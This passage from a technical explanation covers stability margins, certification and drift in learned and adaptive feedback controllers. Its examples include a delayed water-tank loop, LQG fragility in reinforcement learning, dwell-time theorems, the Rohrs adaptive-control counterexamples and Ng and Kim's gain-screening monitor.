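At k = 1.2, replacing the pump with one 35% stronger would make the loop unstable. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (Shin, He and Tsourdos, 2019) gives a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45° as typical design criteria. For the tank, both criteria limit k to 0.785, well below the 1.2 in the original rule. A gain of 1.1 would pass the exceedance rule for the 8 cm surge but fail these criteria, because it leaves too little room for the plant to change.

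The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a larger phase margin where a flight control system might make the airframe vibrate. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) gives a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least 60° for any single feedback loop. Both may shrink linearly to zero beyond the aircraft's design dive speed, and a manufacturer may justify other criteria. The document is guidance, and the regulation behind it, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, requires "a proper margin of stability". US military specifications for piloted aircraft have used margins of 6 dB and 45° below the frequency of the first structural vibration, and 8 dB and 60° above it, where models are less accurate. A 60° requirement would end the tank's range at k = 0.524, barely above the baseline.

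### When gain and delay change together

Each margin assumes that only the gain or only the phase changes. The tank's loop is stable exactly when its gain multiplied by its total delay is below π/2, or about 1.57. At k = 0.785, either the gain or the delay can almost double before the loop becomes unstable. But if both rise by half, the product is 0.785 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.77 and the loop is unstable. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) points out that an arbitrarily small combined change in gain and phase can destabilise a system whose separate margins are large.

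The disk margin covers combined changes. Imagine multiplying the action by a complex number, whose size changes the gain and whose angle shifts the phase. In the symmetric version, the loop must stay stable for every factor of the form

(1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

These factors fill a disk in the complex plane that contains 1, the unchanged loop, and whose size depends on α. For real values of δ, the disk covers gain factors from (2−α)/(2+α) to (2+α)/(2−α), and the largest pure phase shift is 2 · arctan(α/2). The tank's largest admissible α is about 0.88 at k = 0.5, 0.56 at k = 0.785 and 0.22 at k = 1.2. For k = 0.5, this guarantees stability for gain factors between 0.39 and 2.58 and phase shifts of up to 48°. These upper limits are smaller than the separate margins of 3.14 and 61° because the guarantee also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

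### High reward with almost no margin

The linear-quadratic regulator is a classical case in which the optimal controller also has good margins. It minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions for a linear plant whose full state it can measure. In continuous time, the loop stays stable if the controller's gain falls by less than half or rises by any amount, and the phase margin is at least 60°.

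Most controllers measure only part of the state. The optimal design then combines the regulator's gains with a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest from past measurements and a model of the plant. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this combination, called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, has no guaranteed margins. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each action, so if the real actuator is slightly stronger than the modelled one, the feedback acts on wrong estimates.

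Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) work through a version of Doyle's example in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The plant has two states that each tend to grow by about 10.5% per 0.1-second step, and the sensor measures only the first. The optimal controller keeps the loop stable only while the plant's gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its modelled value, so an actuator that is 0.1% too strong destabilises it. The phase margin is 0.07°.

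Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward is the negative of the LQG cost, because the LQG controller is then the best possible policy and successful training leads towards it. Venkataraman and Seiler drew 100,000 random policies, each with four adjustable numbers, and kept the one with the highest reward. Its LQG cost was 8% above the optimum. The loop was stable for gain factors from 0.9626 to 1.0059, and the phase margin was about 0.4°. These margins are slightly better than those of the optimal controller. Even so, a policy trained in simulation with such margins would probably fail on the real plant, and one trained on a particular robot might fail on another of the same type.

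Doyle's plant is unstable, but the weakness also appears in stable plants. Venkataraman and Seiler's second example is a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow motion of the whole body and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. They repeated the random search 100 times and got costs between 0.0076 and 0.0087, all fairly close to the optimum of 0.0072. But the largest gain factor inside the disk margin ranged from 1.012 to 1.396. Policies with nearly the same reward differed greatly in robustness, so an operator who monitors only the reward can't tell a fragile policy from a fairly robust one.

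On Doyle's plant, adding stronger random disturbances during training made the margins smaller. A disturbance enters the loop from outside, whereas an error in the plant's gain changes the loop itself, so a policy that handles disturbances well can still handle gain errors badly. Raising the penalty on deviations from the target also made the margins worse.

As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose disturbing the loop during training. They multiply the action by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, redrawn for each collection of data. A policy that is stable only for the exact model then earns a poor average reward. In the tank, for example, b = 0.5 would sometimes raise the effective gain to 1.5k. Any k above about 1.05 would then produce growing swings in some trials, and over long trials these swings would dominate the average reward.

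Venkataraman and Seiler tried six values of b from 0 to 0.5, with 100 searches for each. On both plants, increasing b increased the disk margin but worsened performance. The method needs no model of the plant and works with most training algorithms. But they don't prove that a given b produces a given margin, and they leave the method's theoretical basis to future work. Training with varied gains also doesn't directly test the policy against extra delay.

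### Margins of a nonlinear policy

The policies in these examples are linear, so one calculation gives a margin that holds in every state. A neural network's gain may vary with the state.

Suppose a learned policy for the tank changes its action by 0.5 for each centimetre of error up to 2 cm, and by 2 for each further centimetre. With a steady inflow of 0.5 cm per time unit, the level balances 1 cm above the target. The local gain there is 0.5, and small disturbances die out with the comfortable margins in the table. With a steady inflow of 3 cm per time unit, the level can balance only at 3 cm above the target. The local gain there is 2, which exceeds the stability limit of 1.57, so even the smallest disturbance grows into larger and larger swings. An engineer who tested the loop only near its target would have measured a gain margin of 9.9 dB and missed this instability.

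A gain margin measured near upright also doesn't account for the size of the disturbance. With the rule u = −0.7x, the stick returns to upright as long as the action is between 0.2 and 2.2 times the lean, so near upright the loop tolerates a 71% drop in gain. But with an actuator limit of 1, the stick can't recover from a lean of more than 5. For an unstable plant such as the stick, too little gain is as dangerous as too much, so engineers need a margin in both directions.

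Shin and colleagues measured the gain and phase margins of a learned autopilot for a simulated tail-controlled air vehicle. Their policy reads the vehicle's angle of attack, speed and height and sets the four gains of a standard autopilot. They regard classical linear analysis as hard to apply to this controller, so they tested the loop directly. To find the gain margin, they placed an extra gain in front of the actuator and raised it until the loop became unstable. To find the phase margin, they replaced the extra gain with a delay Δt and raised that until the loop oscillated. They computed the phase margin as 360° · f · Δt, where f is the frequency of the oscillation. At heights of 6, 8 and 10 km, the gain margin exceeded 6 dB and the phase margin exceeded 45°.

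For a linear loop, this procedure gives the same answers as the formulas. In the tank at k = 0.5, the loop begins to oscillate at 0.5 radians, or 0.08 cycles, per time unit when the extra delay reaches 2.14, and 360° × 0.08 × 2.14 gives the 61° in the table. For a nonlinear policy, the result applies only to the simulated manoeuvre, because a larger turn or a different angle of attack can change both the policy's gains and the frequency of the oscillation. The trials can therefore reveal a bad policy, but they can't certify that a policy is good throughout its operating range. Shin and colleagues trained the policy for heights up to 14 km but present results only up to 10 km. They tested higher gains but not lower ones, although the air vehicle is unstable without control. They also varied gain and delay separately, so the tests don't cover combined changes.

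### Training inside a disk margin

A certificate has to cover the policy's nonlinearity without testing every state. Junnarkar and colleagues do this by replacing each nonlinear element with an inequality that it always satisfies. Many networks use the function tanh as their activation function, the nonlinear element in each unit. Its output w always lies between zero and its input v, which implies

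w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Such an inequality is called a quadratic constraint. It can prove stability for the tank without its delay when u = −w, where w = φ(kx) and φ satisfies the constraint. With the Lyapunov function V = x², the rate of change is dV/dt = −2xw. The constraint w(kx − w) ≥ 0 means that xw is at least w²/k, so dV/dt is at most −2w²/k, which is never positive. The level therefore never moves further from its target for any such φ.

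For a whole network with a required disk margin, the method has five steps:

1. Write the plant and policy as one linear system connected to the activation functions and to an unknown block Δ, which stands for all the changes of size α that the loop must survive.
2. Describe each activation function by the constraint above, and Δ by ∫(α²v² − w²)dt ≥ 0, where v and w are its input and output. This is an integral quadratic constraint, because it holds for a total over time. It allows Δ to have memory, to be nonlinear and to vary over time.
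3. Look for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀXx, where X is a matrix, such that dV/dt plus a weighted sum of the constraint terms is never positive. The constraint terms add up to at least zero over time, so V can't rise above its starting value. Every term is quadratic, which reduces the search to a matrix inequality that standard software can solve.
4. Carry out one step of ordinary reinforcement learning, which may break the margin.
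5. If the new weights satisfy the matrix inequality for some X, keep them. Otherwise, move them to the nearest weights that do. This move is called a projection.

The projection is the hardest part to compute because the inequality contains products of the network's weights and the entries of X, and there is no efficient general method for solving such problems. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore change variables to find a suitable X first, then hold it fixed while they look for the nearest acceptable weights. These weights are the nearest for that X, but a different X might have allowed a smaller correction.

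They tested the method on a simulated steel rod that stands on a cart, with a sensor that measures the position of the rod's tip. The required disk had α = 0.353. By the formulas above, this guarantees margins for gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43, or about 3 dB, and phase shifts of up to 20°. These margins are well below the usual criteria of 6 dB and 45°. They trained each of four controllers three times, using a reward that favours small motions and small forces and is at most 4,000.

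| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | none | about 3,000 |
| Recurrent neural network | none | about 3,000 |
| Recurrent neural network with projection | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with projection | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The guarantee reduced the recurrent network's reward by a quarter, but compared with a linear controller under the same guarantee, the network recovered half of the reward lost to the constraint. Each was run only three times, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

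Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margin for a model with a rigid rod but trained the policy on a model with a flexible one. They did this deliberately, to show that a designer can work with a simple model, and margins exist partly to cover what such a model omits. But the flexible rod falls outside the certified disk. With the paper's masses and damping and the usual stiffness of steel, the tip responds at its resonance about 30 times as strongly as the rigid model predicts, while the disk covers a factor of at most 1.43. The trained policy may still be stable on the flexible rod, for instance if it reacts weakly at that frequency, but the certificate doesn't prove that it is.

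The simulation also capped the force at 20 newtons, but the certified model has no cap. A designer can describe a cap by the same constraint as tanh, because its output also lies between zero and its input. Over an unlimited range, though, that constraint allows zero output, which can't stabilize a plant that needs control. A certificate for a capped action must therefore apply only to a limited region of states, as in the earlier stick example.

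### Certificates with an actuator limit

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) includes the torque cap. The controller must balance a pendulum upright using a motor barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. At every moment, the actual torque may differ from the capped command by up to 25%, which covers every constant gain factor from 0.75 to 1.25. The certificate defines a region of starting states that the pendulum can't leave, and the researchers measure the region's area in the plane of angle and angular speed.

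The method trains the policy and a Lyapunov-like function together. An adversarial search looks for states and torque errors that violate the conditions, and training corrects the violations it finds. A separate program then verifies the final network by dividing the states into boxes and computing guaranteed bounds on the conditions for each box. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the box further. Such a program can analyse the actual sine function, cap and network, whereas the matrix inequality replaces them with constraints.

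For the same controller and function, the matrix inequality certified an area of 0.80 and the box-by-box program certified 6.0. Training the function alone raised the certified area to 7.1, and training the policy as well raised it to 8.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from a tighter proof for the same controller. An engineer who sets a permitted range from the matrix inequality may rule out many safe policies.

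The full method was more precise than the matrix inequality but took almost two hours on a fast graphics processor, compared with about two seconds, for a pendulum with two states and a controller with two more. The number of boxes can grow very quickly as states are added. The certified 25% increase in gain is only about 1.9 dB. Because the constraint applies separately at each moment, it doesn't cover delays. When the command passes through zero, the constraint requires the error to be zero too, but a delayed actuator would still be carrying out the earlier command. Junnarkar and colleagues list as future work an extension to integral constraints, which allow for memory.

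Other researchers put the guarantee at a different point in training. *React to Surprises* (2025) builds robust stability into the policy class, so that every choice of weights gives a stable loop under the stated assumptions. Its stated aim is to separate stability from the choice of training algorithm, reward and data. Ordinary gradient steps then need no projection, but the designer must find a class that is still flexible enough to contain good policies. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), the policy is trained first and deployed only if its fixed weights satisfy a matrix inequality, which serves as the certificate. If they don't, training can resume with a penalty for the violation. The penalty is a heuristic and may never produce an acceptable policy, but such a failure delays deployment without making it unsafe.

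### Limits on how fast the action may change

Engineers often limit how fast an action can change to protect machinery from sudden commands, and every actuator also has a maximum speed. Such a limit reduces the damage that a single bad command can do, but it can also destabilise a loop with good margins.

Let R be the largest change in the tank's pump rate per time unit. The controller asks for v(t) = −k · x(t−1), and the actual pump rate u moves towards v no faster than R. In a large swing, u changes relatively little during one time unit, so the level one unit ago was approximately x − u. The gap between the requested and actual rates is then

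v − u ≈ −k(x − u) − u = −[kx + (1 − k)u].

The pump rate u rises or falls at full speed R, depending on the sign of the bracket. Since u is the rate of change of the level, the loop behaves like a double integrator, a plant that accumulates its input twice. The input changes sign whenever the state crosses the line kx + (1 − k)u = 0.

The position of this line determines whether large swings shrink or grow. For k below 1, the pump starts to slow before the level reaches the target, and the swings shrink. At k = 1, the pump reverses almost exactly at the target. For k above 1, it reverses after the level has passed the target, so each large swing is bigger than the last. Without the rate limit, the loop is stable up to k = 1.57.

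With an 8 cm surge and R = 1, the level at k = 0.5 dips 1.0 cm below the target before it settles, compared with 0.3 cm without the limit. At k = 1.2, it falls 8.3 cm below the target instead of 5.6 cm, then rises 8.7 cm above it, and the swings keep growing.

Small swings still die out at k = 1.2, because the limiter has little effect on them. Swings grow only if their amplitude exceeds 4.5R, where the oscillation is steady. Doubling R to 2 raises this threshold to 9 cm, and the same surge causes swings of 7.9 and 7.7 cm, which shrink slowly. With R = 1, an engineer who tested the loop with 2 cm disturbances would find it stable and see no sign that a disturbance four times as large would cause growing swings.

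The cause is phase lag. A rate-limited actuator can't reverse its command at once, and in large swings its output can lag almost a quarter of a cycle behind the request. A linear smoothing filter also adds lag, but the amount is the same for small and large swings, so the ordinary margin calculation covers it. In the tank, a filter with a time constant of 0.5 lowers the stability limit from k = 1.57 to about 1.22, and a time constant of 1 lowers it to about 1.13. A designer can account for the filter's effect in advance, but for a rate limiter the designer must also know the largest swing that will occur in the loop.

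The best-known case is the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter, one of which crashed on the island of Långholmen in central Stockholm during an air show on 8 August 1993. The Swedish accident investigation board (SHK) examined the crash in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). The Local reports that repeated stick movements had overloaded the control system, and that the same pilot had crashed another Gripen while attempting to land in 1989. Control engineers treat the two accidents as standard examples of rate limiting. The control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow the rapid stick movements, and the resulting lag made the pilot's corrections arrive too late. The flight control software was conventional and did not involve learning.

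A learned policy that reacts sharply to large errors can produce the same demand, and adding a rate limit after training changes the loop the policy was trained for. The limiter therefore belongs in both the training simulation and the stability analysis. For the tank's 8 cm surge, the designer can keep k below 1, or set R clearly above 1.8 if the range is to extend to 1.2.

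## Is it safe to move between settings that are each stable?

The margins in the tank's table apply to a constant gain, but a learning algorithm keeps changing the gain. A loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable because the settings change. In his work on neural controllers, Matthew Kretchmar distinguished static stability, which is stability when the weights are fixed, from dynamic stability, which must hold while the weights change.

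### Two stable settings that diverge together

Consider a plant whose state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and a controller with two approved settings. The first setting gives the closed loop

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂,

and the second gives

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.1x₂.

In matrix form these are dx/dt = A₁x and dx/dt = A₂x, with A₁ = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and A₂ = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1]. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± 3.16i, so with either setting the state circles the resting point about once every two time units, and its swings shrink as e^(−0.1t).

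With A₁, the state follows a slowly shrinking ellipse that is √10 ≈ 3.16 times as tall (in x₂) as it is wide (in x₁). With A₂, the ellipse is 3.16 times as wide as it is tall. A state that starts at (1, 0) under A₁ reaches the tall end of its ellipse, at (0, −3.01), after a quarter of a cycle, or 0.497 time units. This point is on the short axis of the A₂ ellipse, so if the controller then switches to A₂, another quarter of a cycle takes the state to (−9.05, 0). Each quarter cycle multiplies the distance from rest by about 3.0. If the controller keeps switching every quarter cycle, the distance grows by a factor of about 61,000 over ten intervals, which take less than five time units.

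The timing of the switches matters as much as the settings. If the controller switches every half cycle instead, the state returns to the axis where it started, about 10% closer to rest, and the loop settles. An engineer who tested that schedule would see nothing wrong. Testing intermediate settings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the state also decays as e^(−0.1t) under every weighted average of A₁ and A₂. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that such systems with two state components are well known. As its title indicates, even a system that is stable under every periodic schedule may be unstable under an irregular one.

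### How long to wait between changes

Energy functions show both the cause and a cure. For the two settings, let

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂².

While A₁ is active, the terms in x₁x₂ cancel and dV₁/dt = −0.2V₁. V₂ falls at the same rate while A₂ is active. But neither function has to fall while the other setting is active. At each switch, the relevant energy changes from V₁ to V₂ or back, and the new value can be up to 10 times the old one.

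If the controller then waits for a time τ, the energy shrinks by the factor e^(−0.2τ). A switch followed by a wait therefore reduces the energy whenever 10 · e^(−0.2τ) < 1, which means

τ > ln 10 / 0.2 ≈ 11.5 time units.

This bound is almost exact, because switching every 11.42 time units (23 quarter cycles) still makes the state grow by 0.9% per switch when it starts from the point used above.

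A fixed minimum of this kind is a dwell time. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the wait needs to be long enough only on average. They allow at most

N₀ + t/τ_D

switches in any period of length t, where τ_D is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, permits occasional bursts. Suppose every setting in a closed and bounded set gives a stable linear loop, with a shared decay rate. Their theorem guarantees a finite τ_D above which the switched loop is exponentially stable, whatever the value of N₀. If the energy functions fall at a rate of at least 2λ₀ and differ by at most a factor of μ, then

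V(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln μ/τ_D − 2λ₀)t) · V(0),

and any τ_D above ln μ / (2λ₀) is enough. For the example, μ = 10 and 2λ₀ = 0.2, which gives 11.5 again. The chatter bound doesn't affect whether the loop settles, but it does affect how far the state may travel first. With N₀ = 3, the bound allows the energy to rise a thousandfold before it decays, so a loop that satisfies the theorem may still leave its safe set.

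To apply the theorem, an engineer needs an energy function for each setting, a decay rate that all the functions meet, and the largest ratio μ between any two of them. In practice this requires a model of the closed loop at every permitted setting. If one energy function works for all settings, then μ = 1 and stability requires no wait between changes. This was true of the stick with a relative bound on its learned correction, because V = x² fell at every step for every permitted gain. A designer may still want an impact window there, since a slow fault can take longer to appear than the loop takes to settle.

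Hespanha and Morse point out that a fixed dwell time can itself be dangerous, because it keeps even a bad controller in the loop until the time is up, and the state of a nonlinear plant can escape to infinity in the meantime. A change rule should therefore allow a return to the fallback controller without the wait, as the tank's rule does when it restores k = 0.5 at once. The average form of the theorem permits this if such returns are rare enough to fit within the allowance.

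Hespanha and Morse also slow the switching, but without a timer. A supervisor keeps an error score for each of m candidate models of the plant, in which old errors fade at the rate 2λ. It switches controllers only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. They prove that the average time between switches is then at least ln(1+h)/(2λm), apart from an initial burst, even with noise and disturbances. A designer can lengthen this time by raising h, which requires a larger difference in scores, or by lowering λ, which makes old errors fade more slowly. The proof assumes that one candidate model matches the plant exactly, which is a strong assumption for a machine that ages.

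### Small steps instead of long waits

A controller can also change its settings gradually. Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, showed that a loop whose matrix A(t) changes continuously is stable if the loop frozen at each moment is stable and A changes slowly enough. Howard Rosenbrock had already proved this by a continuity argument, and Desoer added explicit bounds on the speed. Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, give bounds for plants in both continuous and discrete time. These bounds require a limit on how fast A changes and a decay estimate that holds for all the frozen loops.

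The two-setting example shows how such a bound arises. Let the upper right entry of A be √10 · r and the lower left entry −√10/r. Then r ≈ 0.316 gives A₁, r ≈ 3.16 gives A₂, and the values between them lead smoothly from one to the other. With the energy V = x₁²/r + r·x₂², the rate of change satisfies

dV/dt ≤ (−0.2 + |dr/dt|/r) · V.

The loop is stable if r always changes at a relative rate below 0.2, or roughly 20% per time unit. Moving from A₁ to A₂ multiplies r by 10, which takes at least ln 10 / 0.2 ≈ 11.5 time units. By this proof, a gradual move therefore takes as long as the average wait between abrupt moves. The bound is conservative for a steady move in one direction, because the change adds energy in one part of a cycle and removes most of it in the next.

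Repeated back-and-forth changes have no such protection. If r varies by 10% around 1, twice in every cycle of the plant's own oscillation, the plant's swings double about every 12 time units, even though the settings stay within a narrow range. Preventing this takes a step limit or an impact window as well as a permitted range, and the designer must translate these into a limit on A. The translation is simple arithmetic for a gain, but for a network's weights it requires a bound on how strongly the weights affect the action.

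### The tank under arbitrary gain changes

When its gain varies, the tank with delayed measurement follows dx/dt = −k(t) · x(t−1). The stability limit is π/2 ≈ 1.57 for a constant gain, but stability is only guaranteed up to 3/2 if the gain varies.

The result goes back to Anatoly Myshkis in the 1950s, and James Yorke extended it in 1970. In the original version, as stated by Stavroulakis and Braverman (2020) in *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations*, every solution tends to zero if the gain and the delay vary continuously, the gain stays above some positive number, and the largest delay multiplied by the largest gain is below 3/2. Stavroulakis and Braverman also prove a version that allows the gain to jump, as it does when an algorithm updates it in steps. This version requires that the gain is never negative, that its integral over all time is infinite, and that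 its integral over each delay period stays below 3/2 by some fixed amount. The tank has a delay of 1, so its range of 0.25 to 1.2 meets these conditions, and the gain can change at any time and by any amount within that range without making the loop unstable.

The proof shows where the 3/2 comes from. Let K be the largest permitted gain, here at least 1. Suppose the level rises through its target at time 0 and was never more than M away from it during the previous two time units. The pump can then move the level at a rate of at most KM. For the next time unit, the controller still works with readings from before the crossing. The reading used at time t dates from 1 − t time units before the crossing, when the level was at most KM(1−t) below the target. The level therefore rises no faster than

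KM · min(1, K(1−t)).

After one time unit, the readings show a level above the target, and the pump starts to lower it. The total permitted rise over that time unit is at most (K − ½)M. This is less than M exactly when K is below 3/2, and in that case each swing is smaller than the largest recent deviation.

With K = 1.2 the factor is 0.7. Once the level has crossed the target after the 8 cm surge, no sequence of permitted gains can take it more than 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 cm away. The constant gain of 1.2 reached exactly that depth, so it was the worst case. The argument also extends the earlier result that constant gains between about 0.38 and 1.12 kept the tank within its exceedance rule after an 8 cm surge. With K = 1.12 the level can fall at most 4.96 cm below the target, and with a gain of at least 0.38 the first exceedance ends within 2 time units. If an operator narrows the permitted range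 to these values, the gain can vary in any way within it and the tank will still keep to the rule after a single 8 cm surge from rest.

The feedback doesn't have to be linear either. *Four theorems and one conjecture* explains that Yorke's theorem covers nonlinear equations under a similar bound, with an extra condition that prevents the state from coming to rest away from zero. A neural policy for the tank qualifies if its action always opposes the measured error and is between, say, 0.25 and 1.2 times the error's size. If a steady inflow shifts the resting level, the same limits must apply to deviations from the new level.

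The constant 3/2 can't be raised for general gains and delays. The counterexamples that *Four theorems and one conjecture* attributes to Myshkis use a constant gain and a varying delay. Louisell's *Delay Differential Systems with Time-Varying Delay* describes a system that is stable under every fixed delay in a certain range but can have an unbounded solution when the delay varies within that range. For the tank with a gain of up to 1.2, the theorem allows the delay to vary freely up to just under 1.25 time units. The earlier delay margin, which assumed constant gain and delay, was 1.31.

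### Learning adds a second feedback loop

In the ordinary control loop, the error determines the action. A learning controller also uses the error, or a reward computed from it, to choose its settings. The settings affect the next errors, which affect the next settings, so learning adds a second loop around the first. Even if the plant and controller are both linear, the whole system is nonlinear, because the action is the product of a gain and a state that influence each other.

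The 3/2 theorem and the dwell time theorem hold for every schedule of changes that respects their limits, including one that a learning algorithm chooses in response to the error. Without such limits, the second loop can drive the settings into an unstable region while the plant seems well controlled.

Suppose the tank's learning rule is dk/dt = 0.1 · y², where y is the measured error, so the gain k rises as long as an error remains. If the sensor has a fast ripple of 0.1 cm (root mean square) that the pump can't remove, the gain rises indefinitely by about 0.001 per time unit. It climbs from 0.5 to the stability limit of 1.57 in about 1,070 time units, and for most of that time the level stays close to its target. Halving the ripple only slows the climb by a factor of four.

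### The Rohrs counterexamples

This kind of drift was central to a dispute about adaptive control, in which controllers adjust their own gains during operation. By 1980 researchers had proved several adaptive methods stable, but their proofs relied on exact knowledge of part of the plant's structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) examined what happens when the plant has fast dynamics that the designer left out of the model, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

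Rohrs and colleagues studied methods that compute each gain by multiplying the tracking error by a measured signal and integrating the product. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, because sin² averages ½. The integral of a constant grows without limit. They proved that the path from error to gains therefore has infinite gain in the input–output sense, so the small-gain theorem can't establish that the complete loop is stable.

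They then simulated a nominally first-order plant with two additional fast, heavily damped components. They used a controller with two adjustable gains to try to make the plant behave like a reference model.

| Command signal | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
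| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but a gain drifts until the loop is unstable, within 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | the same kind of drift, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the extra components bring the loop's lag to 180°, so the adaptation reinforces the oscillation. In the first simulation, the loop became violently unstable while its gains were still well inside the region that was stable according to a linearised analysis, so a range check on the gains would not have raised an alarm. At 8 radians per second and with the constant disturbance, slow drift caused the instability, as in the tank. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues saw this drift for a sinusoidal disturbance at every frequency they tried. They found that a smaller disturbance delayed the instability but did not prevent it.

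In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explained that a constant command causes trouble because it doesn't determine both gains. All the gain pairs along a line give the same steady output, and a disturbance can push the gains along this line with little visible effect until they reach a part where the system is unstable. A varied command narrows the line to a single pair. Neural policies have many more combinations of weights that behave the same in ordinary operation, so they may drift in a similar way.

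Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the methods, as published, were suitable only where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" could guarantee stability. Åström was more optimistic and suggested monitoring whether the incoming data are informative enough to fit a model. If they aren't, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

### Remedies for drift

The most direct remedy is projection, which stops a setting at the edge of a bounded set. In the tank, an upper limit of 1.2 stops the gain from rising further, and the 3/2 theorem then guarantees stability. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, prove that projection can make an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics if the plant is linear and sensors measure its whole state. Their proof uses the fact that while a setting is held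 at the boundary, the system is an ordinary linear one, whose properties engineers can calculate. *Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems with State Variables Accessible* uses projection to derive a range of delays for which all signals stay bounded. The limit has to be well chosen, because if the tank's upper limit were 1.6, projection would hold the gain in the unstable region.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. If the tank's algorithm ignored errors below 0.3 cm, the sensor ripple would no longer raise the gain. The designer needs to know how large the ripple can become, since a ripple above the threshold would restart the drift. The controller also stops improving once its errors fall below the threshold.

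Leakage pulls each setting back towards a reference value. For the tank, the rule becomes

dk/dt = 0.1 · [y² − σ(k − 0.5)],

and the gain settles where the two terms balance, at k = 0.5 + (mean of y²)/σ. With σ = 0.05, the 0.1 cm ripple raises it only to 0.7. But a ripple of 0.32 cm would push the balance point to about 2.5, far beyond the stability limit. Leakage, like the penalty on weight changes in the Frozen Lake experiment, discourages large changes without ruling them out. It also pulls the gain away from a good value if that value is far from the reference.

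Slower adaptation slows drift proportionally, so a tenth of the learning rate gives the operator ten times as long to notice it. The conditions of the slow-variation theorem also become easier to satisfy. But slower adaptation doesn't remove the drift, and it makes the controller less able to respond when the plant really changes.

### Margins measured window by window

An adaptive controller has no single gain or phase margin, because its settings and therefore its loop keep changing. In *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues (2009) estimate a delay margin for each of a series of short time windows. Within each window, they replace the adaptation rule with a linear approximation whose strength is the adaptation rate Γ multiplied by the mean square of the state in that window. They then calculate how much extra delay this approximate loop could have before becoming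 unstable.

The paper's main example is an unstable plant with one state and one unknown coefficient, which the controller learns. In the first one-second window, the estimated delay margin was 0.344 seconds, while simulating the actual adaptive loop gave about 0.407 seconds. By the paper's formula, a controller frozen at its initial setting would tolerate a delay of 0.592 seconds, and one frozen at the correct final setting would tolerate 0.570 seconds. The adapting loop thus tolerated less delay than the fixed loop at either end of the adaptation. An engineer who calculated margins only for fixed settings would overestimate how robust the controller was.

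The length of the window hardly changed the average estimate, which was 0.319, 0.319 and 0.318 seconds for windows of 1, 5 and 10 seconds. Longer windows gave steadier values but averaged out brief changes. Across a range of values for the unknown coefficient, simulated margins were about 20 to 30% above the estimates, so the estimates were conservative. Some earlier Lyapunov-based estimates had been too low by a factor of at least a thousand.

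Each estimate can be calculated only after its window has ended. Nguyen and colleagues propose using each result to set the adaptation rate for the next window. To keep the margin constant, the rate must fall when the state's mean square rises. The controller therefore learns most slowly during large disturbances, when fast learning might seem most useful. In *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar adjust the rate during adaptation to meet a phase margin requirement. The method requires the adaptation rule to have a known form and the unknown part of the plant to be almost linear. A deep policy trained by gradient steps on a reward meets neither condition in general.

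### Screening the gains that a learner proposes

A separate monitor need not assume anything about how the algorithm learns. In *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, Ng and Kim (2004) let an arbitrary algorithm propose new gains at every step, and a monitor rejects those that could lead to instability. They argued that testing alone was no substitute, because showing convincingly that 100 aircraft could fly safely for 10,000 hours each would take a million hours of test flights.

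They consider a plant

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t),

where w is a disturbance and the action is u(t) = K(t)·x(t), with a matrix of gains K(t). One step of the closed loop multiplies the state by D(t) = A + B·K(t). A disturbance that arrives now is later multiplied by all the following D matrices in turn, so the product of these matrices must shrink.

Checking the eigenvalues of each D separately doesn't show that switching between them is safe. In Ng and Kim's example, the gains alternate so that D is [0.9, 0; 10, 0.9] at odd steps and [0.9, 10; 0, 0.9] at even steps. Each matrix has only the eigenvalue 0.9, so each would be stable if used alone. But their product has an entry of 100.81, and a small disturbance grows more than a hundredfold every two steps. Even for two known sets of gains, no general procedure can decide whether every order of switching keeps the state bounded.

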